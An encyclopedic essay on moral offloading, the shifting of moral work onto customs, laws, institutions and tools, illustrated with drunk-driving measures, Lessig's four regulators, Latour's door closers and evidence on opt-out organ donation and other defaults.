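# Moral offloading: building moral norms into laws, customs and tools

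## What moral offloading is

Moral offloading means shifting part of the work of acting well from a person's own judgement and will to a law, a custom or a tool. Speed limits and standing orders to charities are examples. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have long written about such arrangements, mostly under other names. Some want to know how much better people behave with this help, while others worry about what happens to judgement, responsibility and moral skill when it is always there.

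The norm against drunk driving is a useful first example because people uphold it in many ways. The simplest is to rely on the driver's conscience. At the end of a dinner, the driver has to notice that the third drink matters, judge whether it matters enough, want to avoid hurting someone more than they want to get home, and then leave the car behind. All of this depends on judgement, which alcohol impairs.

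Choosing a designated driver is an example of moral offloading through custom. Before anyone drinks, the group decides who will stay sober and take the others home. Everyone can still think clearly when they make the decision, and only one person has to resist drinking. Harvard's Center for Health Communication brought the idea to the United States from Scandinavia in 1988, according to its *Harvard Alcohol Project*, and television writers helped by working it into more than 160 prime-time programmes over four years. Roadside surveys on weekend nights found alcohol in 25.9% of drivers in 1986 and 16.9% in 1996. Over the same decade, the share who called themselves designated drivers rose from 5% to 24.7%. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the custom, since new laws and stricter policing arrived in the same years and the campaign had no control group. Some groups also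 simply choose whoever is least drunk, according to *Effectiveness of Designated Driver Promotion Programs to Reduce Alcohol-Impaired Driving is Unknown*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

A legal limit replaces the question "am I fit to drive?" with a number, which in the United States is a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. Breath tests at police checkpoints give drivers a selfish reason to respect the limit, though they still have to stop themselves from driving drunk. According to CDC's *Reducing Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, checkpoint programmes aim to catch drunk drivers and to raise the public's perceived risk of arrest, which requires publicity.

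An ignition interlock removes even that. The driver breathes into a device in the car, which will not start if the driver's alcohol level is above a set limit. The limit is usually 0.02% to 0.04%, well under the American legal limit, as The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving* explains. Most cars with interlocks belong to people convicted of drunk driving. A review of 15 studies, summarised in The Community Guide's *Ignition Interlocks Recommended to Prevent Impaired Driving Re-Arrests*, found that re-arrests fell by a median of 67% relative to comparison groups while the locks were in place. Once the locks were removed, re-arrests returned to about the level of the comparison groups, which suggests that the locks had restrained the drivers without changing their habits.

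### Three conditions

An arrangement counts as moral offloading if:

1. there is a moral norm that a person could follow unaided;
2. part of the work of following it (noticing, deciding, wanting, doing or checking) moves outside the person;
3. people are likelier to comply with the norm when the arrangement is in place than when it is not.

The custom, the legal limit and the lock are all *carriers* of the norm, which means they hold it for the driver. Conscience alone is the baseline, where nothing is offloaded.

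The first condition excludes useful objects that don't replace anyone's effort to keep a norm, such as a storm drain, which prevents a great deal of harm. The second excludes a moving sermon about road deaths, which may strengthen a listener's resolve but leaves all the effort of keeping the norm to the listener. The third condition is factual, so an arrangement can look exactly like moral offloading and turn out not to be. The ignition lock easily meets this condition. The designated driver is a less certain case than its popularity suggests, since *Effectiveness of Designated Driver Programs for Reducing Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, a review of the research, judged the evidence insufficient for both mass campaigns and schemes in bars.

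### Norms, conventions, laws, incentives and defaults

Norms are rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for members of a community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) notes that they can shape behaviour without being written down.

Some rules matter only because others keep them. On a crowded pavement, it helps to walk on the right if everyone else does, though the right-hand side is no better in itself. The philosopher David Lewis called this sort of pattern a convention. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, restate his definition: in some recurring situation, everyone conforms to the pattern, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do, and all of this is common knowledge. Nobody gains by being the only one to depart from a convention, so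 conventions need little policing.

People follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and also to disapprove of those who don't. Mellema and colleagues imagine a pedestrian who keeps to the right on an empty street at midnight, even though there is nobody to bump into. For that pedestrian, the convention has become a norm. A moral norm rests on a person's values, so someone can hold one that no neighbour shares. A law is a norm that an institution has adopted, with stated penalties, and it stays in force whether or not most people obey it. Sometimes the authorities go further and make breaking the rule impossible, as when a school puts up barriers where parents must not park.

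An incentive attaches a reward or penalty to an act without changing the options available. In Britain, Coca-Cola and the government offered designated drivers free soft drinks in pubs. The review of designated-driver research found that incentive schemes in bars and similar places added an average of only 0.9 self-declared designated drivers a night. A default is what happens if a person does nothing. A payroll donation that continues until the employee cancels it relies on a default, so employees who don't bother to cancel keep giving.

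### Where the term comes from

The philosopher Lily Frank used the term "moral offloading" in *What Do We Have to Lose?* (2019). She modelled it on cognitive offloading, psychologists' term for using the body or surroundings to reduce mental effort. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives two examples of cognitive offloading, tilting one's head to read a sideways page and saving passwords on a computer. Frank compares moral offloading to using a phone calendar to keep track of appointments. She suggests that people can similarly hand moral tasks to machines, such as looking after someone, wording a message tactfully, or remembering to send a birthday card.

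Frank imagines a whole society that works this way, a "moral Shangri-La" where shops put sustainable food at eye level, street lighting calms people who are about to fight, and a daily pill keeps people sympathetic to distant earthquake victims. Frank asks whether moral progress would stall there without moral struggle, and thinks it would not. The paper assumes that the technologies work and that their designers are right about morality, and it leaves moral offloading itself for future research.

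Frank's examples are mostly devices, drugs and designed surroundings, but laws and customs do the same job. The nearest precedent for including them is a slightly older paper, *The evolution of morality and its rollback* (Garvey, 2018), in which Garvey argued that legal institutions let people "offload much of the work involved in solving problems of social interaction", such as whom to trust and what to do about cheats. By legal institutions Garvey means law codes, contracts, courts, prisons and police forces, which exist apart from anyone's moral beliefs. A capuchin monkey that gets a worse reward than its neighbour can only become agitated, whereas a person who has suffered a theft can leave much of the indignation, and all of the punishing, to the state. Garvey also conjectures that whatever mental machinery evolved for these problems may have withered since, as the eyes of cave fish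 did. Nobody has shown that it has, but the point about institutions doesn't depend on it.

Garvey does not use the term "moral offloading", however, and its wider sense has no recognised author or standard definition. The three conditions above are one way to define it precisely. Many related terms exist. Magnani, in *Technological Artifacts as Moral Carriers and Mediators*, treats objects as bearers of moral value. Schiaffonati, in *Promises and Perils in Moralizing Technologies*, uses "moralization" to mean deliberately developing technologies that shape moral action and decisions. Much earlier, the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen described institutions as relieving people of the need to make constant decisions.

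### Offsetting, deference, enhancement and disengagement

Suppose the diner who has drunk three glasses drives home anyway and gives money to a road-safety charity the next morning. This is moral offsetting, which the EA Forum's *Moral offsetting* defines as undoing wrongs in one area through donations or other altruistic acts. Foerster's *Moral offsetting* (2019) uses the stock example of a meat eater who donates to an animal welfare charity. An offset is added to the wrong act and does not make such acts less common. Slate Star Codex's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017) separates judging how good a state of the world is from judging what it is right to do. In those terms, the donation may repair the state of the world, but it does not make the drive home any less wrong.

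Suppose instead that the diner asks a wise friend, "Can I drive?", and does as the friend advises. This is deference, and it is closer to moral offloading because the friend does some of the deciding. But the friend judges a single case when asked, whereas a legal limit is set before the dinner and is the same for every driver. The distinction is less clear if the friend always gives the same answer. People can defer even when they are given no reasons. In *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 participants, people accepted a chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma as readily without reasons as with them, and the same held when they believed that the advice came from a human adviser. Handing over a true dilemma is different again. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* discusses a rescuer who can save only one of two patients, equal in all respects, and who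 flips a coin. The coin decides which patient to save, but no norm favoured either one, so the coin could not make a favoured choice more likely.

A pill that strengthened self-control would be moral enhancement. Frank counts such drugs as moral technologies, along with nudges and smart lighting, because they share a purpose. They don't meet the three conditions for moral offloading, because the drug changes the person, who then does all the noticing and refusing unaided. *Software for Moral Enhancement* (2016), a blog essay, uses "moral enhancement" more broadly, for anything that makes it easier to act rightly, which would include most moral offloading.

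Finally, the diner might drive home thinking that everybody does it and that the roads are empty anyway. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement, in which people keep their standards but persuade themselves that breaking them is acceptable. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement* sets out Bandura's four groups of techniques. People make the act sound better with justifications and euphemisms, shift responsibility to someone else or spread it over a group, play down the effects, or blame and dehumanise the victim.

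Pushing the responsibility away is easy to confuse with offloading, because in both cases something leaves the person. In an experiment that *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes, people dividing money with a recipient could involve an AI in the transfer. Those who did so gave significantly less. Prosocial participants, for whom breaking a norm costs more, were likelier to take this way out than selfish ones. The write-up calls this "offloading personal moral responsibility", and the verb is the same, but the blame moved while the norm lost ground, which is the reverse of what an ignition lock does. (When an organisation hides its own choices behind a machine or a procedure in this way, philosophers speak of agency laundering.)

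### Hard cases

**A private habit.** Someone who always takes the bus on Fridays no longer has to decide anything about drinking and driving. Mellema and colleagues describe how, as a habit sets in, the behaviour stops depending on the goal that first prompted it and runs without deliberation. The habit fails the second condition for offloading because it has no outside carrier, and the work has only moved from one part of the person to another. Giving one's car keys to the host on arrival would pass, because the host then does some of the refusing.

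A prison cell prevents drunk driving, but it also prevents sober driving and takes away nearly every other choice, good or bad, so it seems odd to say that the prisoner is keeping the norm with help. An ignition lock blocks one act and leaves the rest of the driver's life alone. The difference is a matter of degree, and the cell is best seen as the far end of the scale, where helping someone keep a norm has become removing them from the situations in which it applies. The threat of prison, by contrast, is ordinary offloading by law, because it works on people who are still free to choose.

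**A chatbot that drafts an apology.** Frank's mention of tactful communication suggests that using a chatbot to draft an apology counts as moral offloading. If the person knows what they did, is sorry, and only lacks the words, the chatbot takes over the phrasing, and the person sends an apology they might never have sent otherwise. All three conditions hold, though the person still does nearly all of the moral work. If the person pastes in an angry message and asks whether they owe an apology at all, they are handing the judgement to the chatbot. Mühlhoff (2026), in *What does “delegation” mean in LLM use*, sorts uses of language models by how much judgement the user hands over and how much control the user keeps over the information the model draws on. Users who give up their own judgement, that control, and the ability to justify the result risk what Mühlhoff calls "moral abdication".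 If the norm is to express remorse that one really feels, a tool that writes apologies for people who feel none increases the number of apologies without increasing compliance with the norm.

Whether a law that enforces a mistaken norm counts as moral offloading depends on what "moral" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes a descriptive sense, which describes a group's morality without endorsing it, from a normative sense, which refers to the code that rational people would put forward. Frank considers only the favourable case, in which the designers have got morality right. The descriptive sense is more useful here because it lets people identify moral offloading before they settle whether the norm is right, but it also means that the term doesn't imply approval. Many slave societies held that slaves ought to obey their masters, and their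 laws made obedience more likely. Garvey notes that those laws usually gave slaves no protection from mistreatment and also stopped them from punishing it themselves. Garvey adds that legal institutions can keep operating even when most people in a state disagree with them. A mistaken norm can therefore remain in law after most people have stopped believing in it.

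## Kinds of moral offloading, from conscience to machine

Forms of moral offloading differ in what the norm is built into and how they make people more likely to follow it. The norm can be built into a custom, a law, an institution or a tool. An institution here means an organisation, such as an employer or a blood service, that runs its own scheme. Any of these can automate part of the right act, make it cheaper, quicker or easier, or increase its reward. A penalty for the wrong act counts as a reward for the right one, because it makes the right act more attractive by comparison.

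### Four carriers and three ways of working

| | Automate | Lower the cost | Raise the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Custom** | Queueing settles whose turn it is | A designated driver spares the rest of the group from staying sober | Passengers frown on anyone who smokes in a shared car without asking |
| **Law** | Employers must withhold income tax from wages | Good Samaritan laws protect rescuers from lawsuits | Police fine drivers for speeding |
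| **Institution** | An employer passes on payroll donations until the employee cancels | A blood service sends a van to workplaces | Pubs give designated drivers free soft drinks |
| **Tool** | An ignition interlock keeps a drunk driver's car from starting | Street bins save people from carrying their litter home | Speed bumps jolt drivers who don't slow down |

Many arrangements belong in more than one cell of the table. Tax withholding, for example, relies on a law that requires it, an employer who does it and, now, software that calculates the amount. Inclusion in the table doesn't mean that an arrangement works. The free soft drinks produced hardly any extra designated drivers.

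*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats norms themselves as technologies, which people invent to solve recurring problems of living together and which then continue to evolve. On this view, queueing belongs in the same table as a litter bin. The description fits some customs better than others. Campaigners deliberately spread the designated-driver custom in the United States, whereas queueing probably had no inventor.

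### A simple model

Some arithmetic helps to compare the three ways of working. Let *m* be the strength of a person's moral motivation, *r* any outside reward for the right act, and *c* its cost. The person does the right act if

m + r ≥ c

In a hypothetical company, employees decide whether to give to charity every month. Their motivation is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and they give if their motivation plus any reward is at least as large as the burden of giving. With a burden of 6 and no reward, 40% give. If a simpler form cuts the burden to 4, 60% give. Keeping the burden at 6 but adding a reward of 2, such as a public thank-you, also brings the figure to 60%, because employees with a motivation of 4 or more now reach 6.

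Now the company makes giving the default. Cancelling saves an employee 6 but takes trouble worth 3, so only the 30% with a motivation below 3 cancel, and the other 70% stay. If *k* is the trouble of leaving the default, the share who comply is (10 − c + r + k) ÷ 10, up to 100%. Once *k* reaches 6, everyone complies regardless of motivation, which is roughly the position of a driver whose car has an ignition lock.

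In the model, the 40% of employees with the strongest motivation give in every case, so when the company rewards all 60% who give, two-thirds of the rewards go to people who needed no encouragement. Employees with a motivation below 4 don't respond to the reward. Convicted drunk drivers have similarly not responded to the threat of a penalty, which is one argument for fitting locks to their cars.

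Real motivation is probably not spread so evenly. If most employees had a motivation between 4 and 6, cutting the cost to 4 would win over nearly all the reluctant ones, but if most were below 3, it would achieve very little. The model also holds *m* fixed when *r* changes, though a reward can weaken people's own moral motivation, an effect known as crowding out. It assumes that everyone weighs the choice, but some people stay with a default because they never think about it. It treats each employee as deciding alone, though people often follow a social norm because others do. It also assumes that giving is right for everyone, including an employee who is deep in debt and has good reason to cancel.

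### Lessig's four regulators

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig arrived at a similar sum by asking what holds people back. Lessig's *The New Chicago School* (1998) introduced the approach as a way to combine economic and norm-based accounts of behaviour, and his *Code 2.0* (2006) illustrates it with smoking. The law forbids smoking on aeroplanes. Norms require a smoker to ask before lighting up in someone else's car, though not at a picnic. The market sets the price of cigarettes. The fourth constraint, which Lessig calls architecture, is the way things are built. A strong-smelling cigarette is harder to smoke in company, and added nicotine makes it harder to give up. Each constraint puts a different kind of burden on the smoker, and the total regulation is the sum of the four.

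Three of Lessig's regulators match carriers in the table: law, custom (norms) and tools (architecture). The market does not, because a price is a way of influencing people that can be used with any carrier. A cigarette tax, for example, is a law that works through the market. Lessig's regulators also cover far more than morality. For example, one airline used architecture to solve a problem that involved no moral norm. After complaints about slow baggage, it parked its planes farther from the baggage hall so that passengers spent the time walking instead of waiting.

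The four can also work through one another. A government that wants people to wear seat belts could require it by law, pay for a campaign to stigmatise those who don't, subsidise insurers to offer discounts to those who do, or make manufacturers build cars that won't start until the belt is fastened. Lessig argues that the choice should depend on values as well as cost. Life imprisonment might deter people from stealing car radios, but so could a radio that works in only one car, and it would avoid a barbaric sentence. According to Lessig's *The Law of the Horse* (1999), norms may work best in a small, close-knit community, with law or the market as substitutes when its ties loosen.

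Mayer-Schönberger (2008) objects that Lessig describes influence as running one way, from markets to technology to society, and that decades of research have discredited this account. The objection is a fair warning against assuming that a tool will do whatever its designer intended. But *Code 2.0* also describes norms and technology changing each other, and explicitly states that a structure influences behaviour without determining it.

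### From conscience to machine

Lessig's regulators also differ in how much they depend on people to enforce them. Laws need police, prosecutors and courts, and norms need neighbours who notice a breach and react. Once a lock is fitted, nobody has to enforce it, and it stops even a thief who doesn't know it is there. Lessig's example is American nuclear missiles, which crews in the silos were originally supposed to launch on orders. Tests showed this was increasingly unreliable, because each crew member had to decide whether to obey. Wiring every missile to one button on the president's desk would solve the problem but also remove a human check on the decision to launch.

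This suggests a spectrum from conscience, where the person does everything, to machines that leave the person nothing to decide. The table below scores six arrangements from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Discretion is how far a person can judge the case at hand and depart from the general rule. Coordination power is how far an arrangement lets many people rely on one another to act in the same way. Depersonalisation here means treating people by category, without regard to who they are, though the word can also mean separating people from their acts and the effects of those acts. The scores are rough judgements about the examples, not measurements.

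| Arrangement | Example | Discretion | Coordination power | Depersonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscience | Drivers judge their own fitness to drive | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Custom | Designated driver | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Incentive | Free soft drinks | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Default | Payroll donation | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Law | Legal alcohol limit | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Machine | Ignition interlock in every car | 1 | 5 | 5 |

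Friends can choose a different designated driver if the usual one is tired. The legal limit is the same however well a driver holds their drink, but a police officer or a judge can still make allowances. The lock can't, even for someone taking an injured child to hospital. But if every car had a lock, road users could count on one another to be sober, which they can't do when each driver relies on conscience. Coordination power doesn't rise steadily down the table, because free drinks and payroll donations give people little reason to rely on one another.

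The order fails more seriously for strictness. A custom can be stricter than a law. Lessig observes that norms restrict American smokers far more than the law does, and that John Stuart Mill, writing in England in 1859, thought stigma and intolerance as great a threat to liberty as the government. Customs can also be harder to change. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that legislators can replace a law when they see the need, whereas norms that people cannot put precisely into words are usually hard to change deliberately. An old custom of this kind is in one respect more like a machine than a statute is, because people follow it without deliberating, while following explicit rules is more like reasoning step by step.

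Tools can leave people plenty of choice. A driver can ignore a seat-belt alarm. In 1996 the US Congress required televisions to include a chip that could block violent programmes, but let parents decide whether to use it. How much a tool constrains people also depends on how easily they can leave. Lessig ranks five online communities by how much their members could be controlled, from a law class's discussion group, which had only norms, to the virtual world Second Life, where software governed nearly everything. Members who disliked the controls could leave, but in some of these communities they would lose a character they had spent a long time building. This is the model's *k* again, and because of it a strict tool may constrain people less than a mild custom in a village that is very hard to leave.

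### Goodness, implementation and coordination

The spectrum describes how people hand over moral work but not why they would accept a cruder rule in exchange. To explain this, Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, adds law to the distinction between axiology (how good a state of the world is) and morality (what it is right to do). He thinks the three differ because each makes a different compromise between goodness, implementation and coordination.

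Under axiology alone, killing an annoying neighbour is no worse than failing to pay for treatment that would save a child abroad, since one person dies either way. Nobody could live by such a demanding standard. Morality makes it manageable by allowing for human limits, since people can't foresee every consequence, get tired, and do better with clear lines than with gradations. It therefore forbids murder but treats most giving as optional. Alexander's example of a workable rule is to donate 10% of one's income, which is less than the full amount axiology would require but more than the law does. Neighbours who share a morality can also trust one another and put pressure on those who break its rules.

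Laws have to work even though some of the police officers and judges who apply them will be mistaken or corrupt. Alexander's example is the moral rule that nobody should have sex with a person who is too immature to consent. If that were the law, the police could break up any relationship they disliked by calling one partner immature, while powerful people could expect the courts to find their own partners mature enough. So the law sets an age instead. Alexander uses 18, though a commenter pointed out that most American states set it lower. Any age limit will be wrong for some people on either side of it, since people mature gradually. But it protects people from arbitrary enforcement, because it takes discretion away from officials as well as from the couple.

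The same commenter objected that only a rule-consequentialist would see morality this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) defines rule-consequentialism as the view that rules should be chosen purely for their good consequences, and that those rules determine which acts are wrong. Deontologists, who believe that some acts are wrong whatever their results, would say that murder is wrong because of what it does to the victim, and would still be wrong if the rule against it did nothing for society. *Deontology for Consequentialists* accuses consequentialists of viewing morality through "consequence-colored lenses", and this criticism seems to apply to Alexander. Alexander's essay partly concedes the point by describing its account of morality as roughly rule-utilitarian.

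The objection needs narrowing, however, because an act-consequentialist can agree with Alexander about how to make moral decisions while disagreeing about what makes an act wrong. Act-consequentialists judge each act by its own results, but most advise people to decide by following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists their reasons: people often don't know the consequences of their acts, finding out can take more effort than the decision is worth, and they make mistakes, especially in their own favour. A further reason, which philosophers dispute, is that people might stop trusting one another if everyone felt free to break a promise whenever they calculated that doing so would have better results.

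A bolder reply, in *Deontology and virtue ethics as "effective theories" of consequentialist ethics*, is that deontology is itself an approximation to consequentialism for people who can't work out the results of their actions. Deontologists would reject that description of their view. But they can still accept Alexander's account of law, which is the part that matters most for moral offloading to law, since someone who thinks exploiting the immature is wrong for reasons unrelated to consequences may still want an age limit that the police can't bend.

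### When tools change the norm

So far the norm has stayed the same while the work of keeping it moved elsewhere. Tools can also change what people think is right. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, describe six ways in which this happens:

- technology adds or removes options;
- it changes the costs of decisions;
- it makes new relationships possible;
- it changes what people expect of each other within a relationship;
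- it shifts the balance of power between them;
- it alters how they perceive a situation.

The table of carriers already includes examples of removing options and changing the consequences of actions. The ignition lock takes away the option of driving drunk, though Danaher and Sætra add that it creates an earlier option for someone else, such as a court that can now order a lock. They also describe many moral rules as strategies for cooperation, which technology can strengthen or weaken by changing what people lose when they break them. Anonymous comments let people be rude with fewer consequences. Camera phones make it riskier for a girl in a strict religious community to break its rules, because anyone might film her. Lessig's account covers much of this, but it mainly concerns how a regulator changes behaviour, while Danaher and Sætra ask what happens to people's moral beliefs.

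Contraception is their clearest example of a norm changing because breaking it became less risky. By one estimate, it cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%. This removed one of the main reasons for the rule against sex outside marriage, and in many societies the taboo faded, although contraception could instead have made the rule easier to live with by making lapses less disastrous. Some couples then had children outside marriage, because they didn't use contraception or because it failed, and the stigma against that weakened too.

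Other changes begin with relationships or perception. Ultrasound scans gave expectant parents a picture of the foetus, which some came to see as a child and others as a patient. When Americans began to shop for cars by phone and internet, they could compare prices and hang up on a pushy dealer. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that salespeople became more honest as a result. This looks like unplanned moral offloading, with buyers' ability to check prices producing some of the honesty that dealers' consciences had not.

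A tool that supports conscience might even change how many people have one. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) explores this with a mathematical model in which pairs of strangers choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Some people are selfish and always prefer to cheat. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation and will cooperate if they think the other person is likely enough to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each person, mutual cheating 1, cheating a cooperator 5 and cooperating with a cheater 0, and that the extra satisfaction is worth another 3. A conditional cooperator will then cooperate only if the chance that the other person does so is at least one half. Strangers can't tell who is who, so if fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, nobody cooperates.

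Ao and Wu then let people act through an AI agent that is unable to cheat, and let the other side see that they are using it. The agent makes their promise to cooperate believable, so cooperation appears where there was none. But selfish people can still cheat those who use the agent, and so earn more. In the model, whichever type earns more becomes more common, so conditional cooperators dwindle until nobody wants the agent any more. By then, there are fewer conditional cooperators than if the agent had never existed. The same logic applies to any visible commitment that binds only one side.

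The result is theoretical, and it depends on people being unable to refuse a partner. When Ao and Wu let people refuse after seeing which agent a partner uses, one possible outcome is that selfish people and conditional cooperators both adopt the agent that can't cheat and refuse anyone who doesn't use it. Selfish people then earn no more than the others, and the conditional cooperators stop declining. Other outcomes of the same game still favour selfish people.

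## Making right action automatic

Arrangements that make the right act automatic differ in how much choice they leave. People can opt out of a default with some effort. A process, such as an employer's withholding of tax, carries out the act without the person doing anything. A blocking design, such as an ignition lock, prevents the wrong act. The French sociologist Bruno Latour gave the best-known account of what happens when people hand a duty to an object in these ways.

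### Handing a duty to an object

*Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour, 1992) begins with a note pinned to the door of a research centre in Paris. On a freezing day, it asked visitors to keep the door closed because the "groom", its automatic closer, was on strike. Without a closer, the centre could try to train every visitor to shut the door. It could instead hire a porter and train only one person, but even a porter who has been reliable for two months may wander off the next day. A mechanical closer takes nearly all its effort at installation and then needs only maintenance. Latour measures an object's work by imagining what people would have to do without it.

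People also have to adapt their behavior to the object, a requirement Latour calls "prescription". A door with a strong spring slams, so regulars learn to pass through quickly while newcomers get bloody noses. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but the door then needs a firm push, which Latour's grandmother and small nephews couldn't manage, and it gets in the way of anyone carrying parcels. The design saves most people some work but makes more for a few whom the designers probably weren't thinking about.

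Engineers can often choose how much of a duty to hand over to objects. In one of Bruno Latour's examples, they can slow traffic at roadworks by trusting drivers to look ahead, putting up a sign, waving a flag or building a speed bump, which the French call a "laid policeman". Latour also describes deciding one morning to drive without his seat belt and giving in after 20 seconds of the car's alarm. He then imagines a car that won't start until the driver buckles up, a mechanic who disconnects the sensor at the driver's request, and engineers who respond with a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes. Latour argues that the morality belongs to the driver, the car, the engineers and the police together, and that sociologists who wonder how such weak-willed people behave so well have overlooked the role of objects.

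Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, reads Latour as saying that a speed bump is a moral agent because it carries a programme of action that enforces a moral rule. Brey also considers an argument by the philosophers Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson that a speed bump differs from a pothole, even if both slow cars equally, because designers have built a purpose into the bump. On their account, this purpose gives the bump a kind of intentionality, which is enough for agency even without a mind.

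Brey accepts that the bump is directed at cars but thinks this comes entirely from the people who planned it. The bump has no beliefs or desires, so it cannot intend a car to slow down. Moral agents, as philosophers usually understand them, can reason about right and wrong, are expected to act on that reasoning, and answer for what they do. People can argue with a police officer but can influence a speed bump only by rebuilding it. Brey proposes calling both the officer and the bump "moral factors", meaning anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. A pothole that happens to slow traffic is an accidental moral factor, and oil that someone pours on the road to cause a crash is an intentional, negative one.

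Latour could reply that people don't act alone either, since the driver buckled up partly because of an alarm. Brey can accept this, because the proposed "structural ethics" studies whole networks of people and things and how to rearrange them for better results. But only the people in the network can be responsible when something goes wrong. That seems the better way to describe moral offloading, in which people can rely on an object to keep a norm but can't shift the blame to it.

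### Organ donation

Organ donation is the most famous case for defaults. Some countries count people as donors unless they object (opt-out), while others require them to sign up (opt-in). *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2003 comparison of 11 European countries, which found average consent rates of 98% in the seven opt-out countries and about 15% in the four opt-in ones. This gap suggested that changing the default could save thousands of lives. However, the 98% were people who had not objected, and many of them may never have thought about the question. The 2003 comparison found a difference of only about 16% in actual donations, and countries with different laws also differ in their hospitals, religions and road deaths.

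Countries that changed their law provide a better test. Dallacker and colleagues tracked organ donation from deceased donors in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after each switched to opt-out. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year before the switch and at much the same rate afterwards. They fell slightly at the switch, but by too little to distinguish from no change.

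Other researchers have reached more favourable results by using countries that kept opt-in to estimate what would have happened without the switch. *Does implementing opt-out solve the organ shortage problem?* found substantially higher donation in Argentina and Wales than in a "synthetic" version of each, built from a weighted mix of the opt-in countries. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched with 18 that didn't. They also found gains in Argentina and Wales, of about five donors per million people a year. But England lost about three per million, and the average gain across the six was 1.2, or 7%, which was not statistically significant. Donation has sometimes risen after a switch to opt-out, but not reliably.

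Organ donation can fall after a country switches to an opt-out system. England and the Netherlands both switched in 2020, and *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed. In England, the share of families who agreed to donation when asked fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the number of deceased donors fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025. The law may not have caused these declines, since the pandemic began in the same year and public opinion of the health service worsened sharply afterwards. A government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the law was unlikely to have caused the fall in consent.

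The Netherlands asked every adult to register a choice and recorded those who didn't reply as having "no objection". Family consent rose from 42% in 2019 to 56% in 2025, but consent across all potential donors stayed at about 35% throughout. The new system also prompted many people to refuse. Among potential donors whose registration staff had checked, the share registered as a "no" rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025, and staff often no longer approached those people's families. Removing these likely refusals from the count raises the family consent rate even if no family changes its mind.

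In both countries, families refused in more than half of the cases where the law had presumed consent from silence. Dutch families usually agreed when their relative had registered a "yes", which is much clearer evidence of the person's wishes than silence. The default made registration automatic, but a donation still depended on relatives and hospital staff. Even *Does changing defaults save lives?*, a 2019 review that is more favourable to presumed consent, calls it one factor among many and stresses investment in organ recovery services. Eight of the ten countries with the most deceased donations in 2022 had opt-out systems, according to *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, but countries usually introduce such laws alongside other reforms.

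A default can also discourage good acts that it doesn't cover. Güntürkün and colleagues found that living donations, mostly of kidneys, fell by an average of 29% after the switch to opt-out. They call this crowding out, though no reward or penalty is involved, and attribute it to people thinking the new law has solved the shortage. In a survey, Austrians, who live under opt-out, were less willing than Germans, who live under opt-in, to give an organ to a friend or a stranger, but equally willing to give one to a close relative.

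The 29% figure is less reliable than it looks. Only England, Scotland and the Netherlands individually had a statistically significant fall, and all three switched during the pandemic. The comparison countries also had the pandemic, but it may have disrupted their transplant surgery less.

### Green electricity, lunch and the average nudge

Defaults have worked much better where nobody else has to agree. *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs* (Ebeling and Lotz, 2015) reports an experiment with about 42,000 households on a German electricity supplier's website. When customers had to tick a box to get green electricity, 7% of those who bought a contract chose it. When the box was already ticked, 69% did, even though it cost slightly more. *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults in the household and business sectors* (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2021)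 reports that most existing customers whom Swiss suppliers had moved to green tariffs were still on them years later. But a green contract doesn't always lead to another wind turbine being built, so the environmental gain may be much smaller than the change in sales.

Defaults have a similar effect on meals. Hansen, Schilling and Malthesen (2021), in *Nudging healthy and sustainable food choices*, varied the default meal on lunch forms for Danish conferences. Only a small minority of guests asked for the vegetarian meal when meat was the default, but more than four-fifths kept the vegetarian meal when it was the default. Whether or not they deserve any credit, those guests ate less meat at that lunch, though not necessarily over the whole day.

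Unticking a box takes a second, so the effort of opting out can't explain effects this large. Güntürkün and colleagues mention two other reasons defaults work: people take the default as a recommendation, and they judge the alternatives against it. A conference guest may read a vegetarian default as a sign of what the organisers consider normal. If so, a default might be less effective when people distrust whoever set it.

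Defaults are a kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves the options and their prices unchanged. Researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, small to medium by the usual conventions. Changes to the structure of a choice, including defaults, worked better than giving people information. But journals prefer to publish successes, so failures are missing from an average of published studies. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier et al., 2022) corrected for this statistically and found an average effect of 0.04, close to zero. Such corrections depend on assumptions about which results are missing, and the studies varied so much that some nudges could work well even if the average one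 doesn't.

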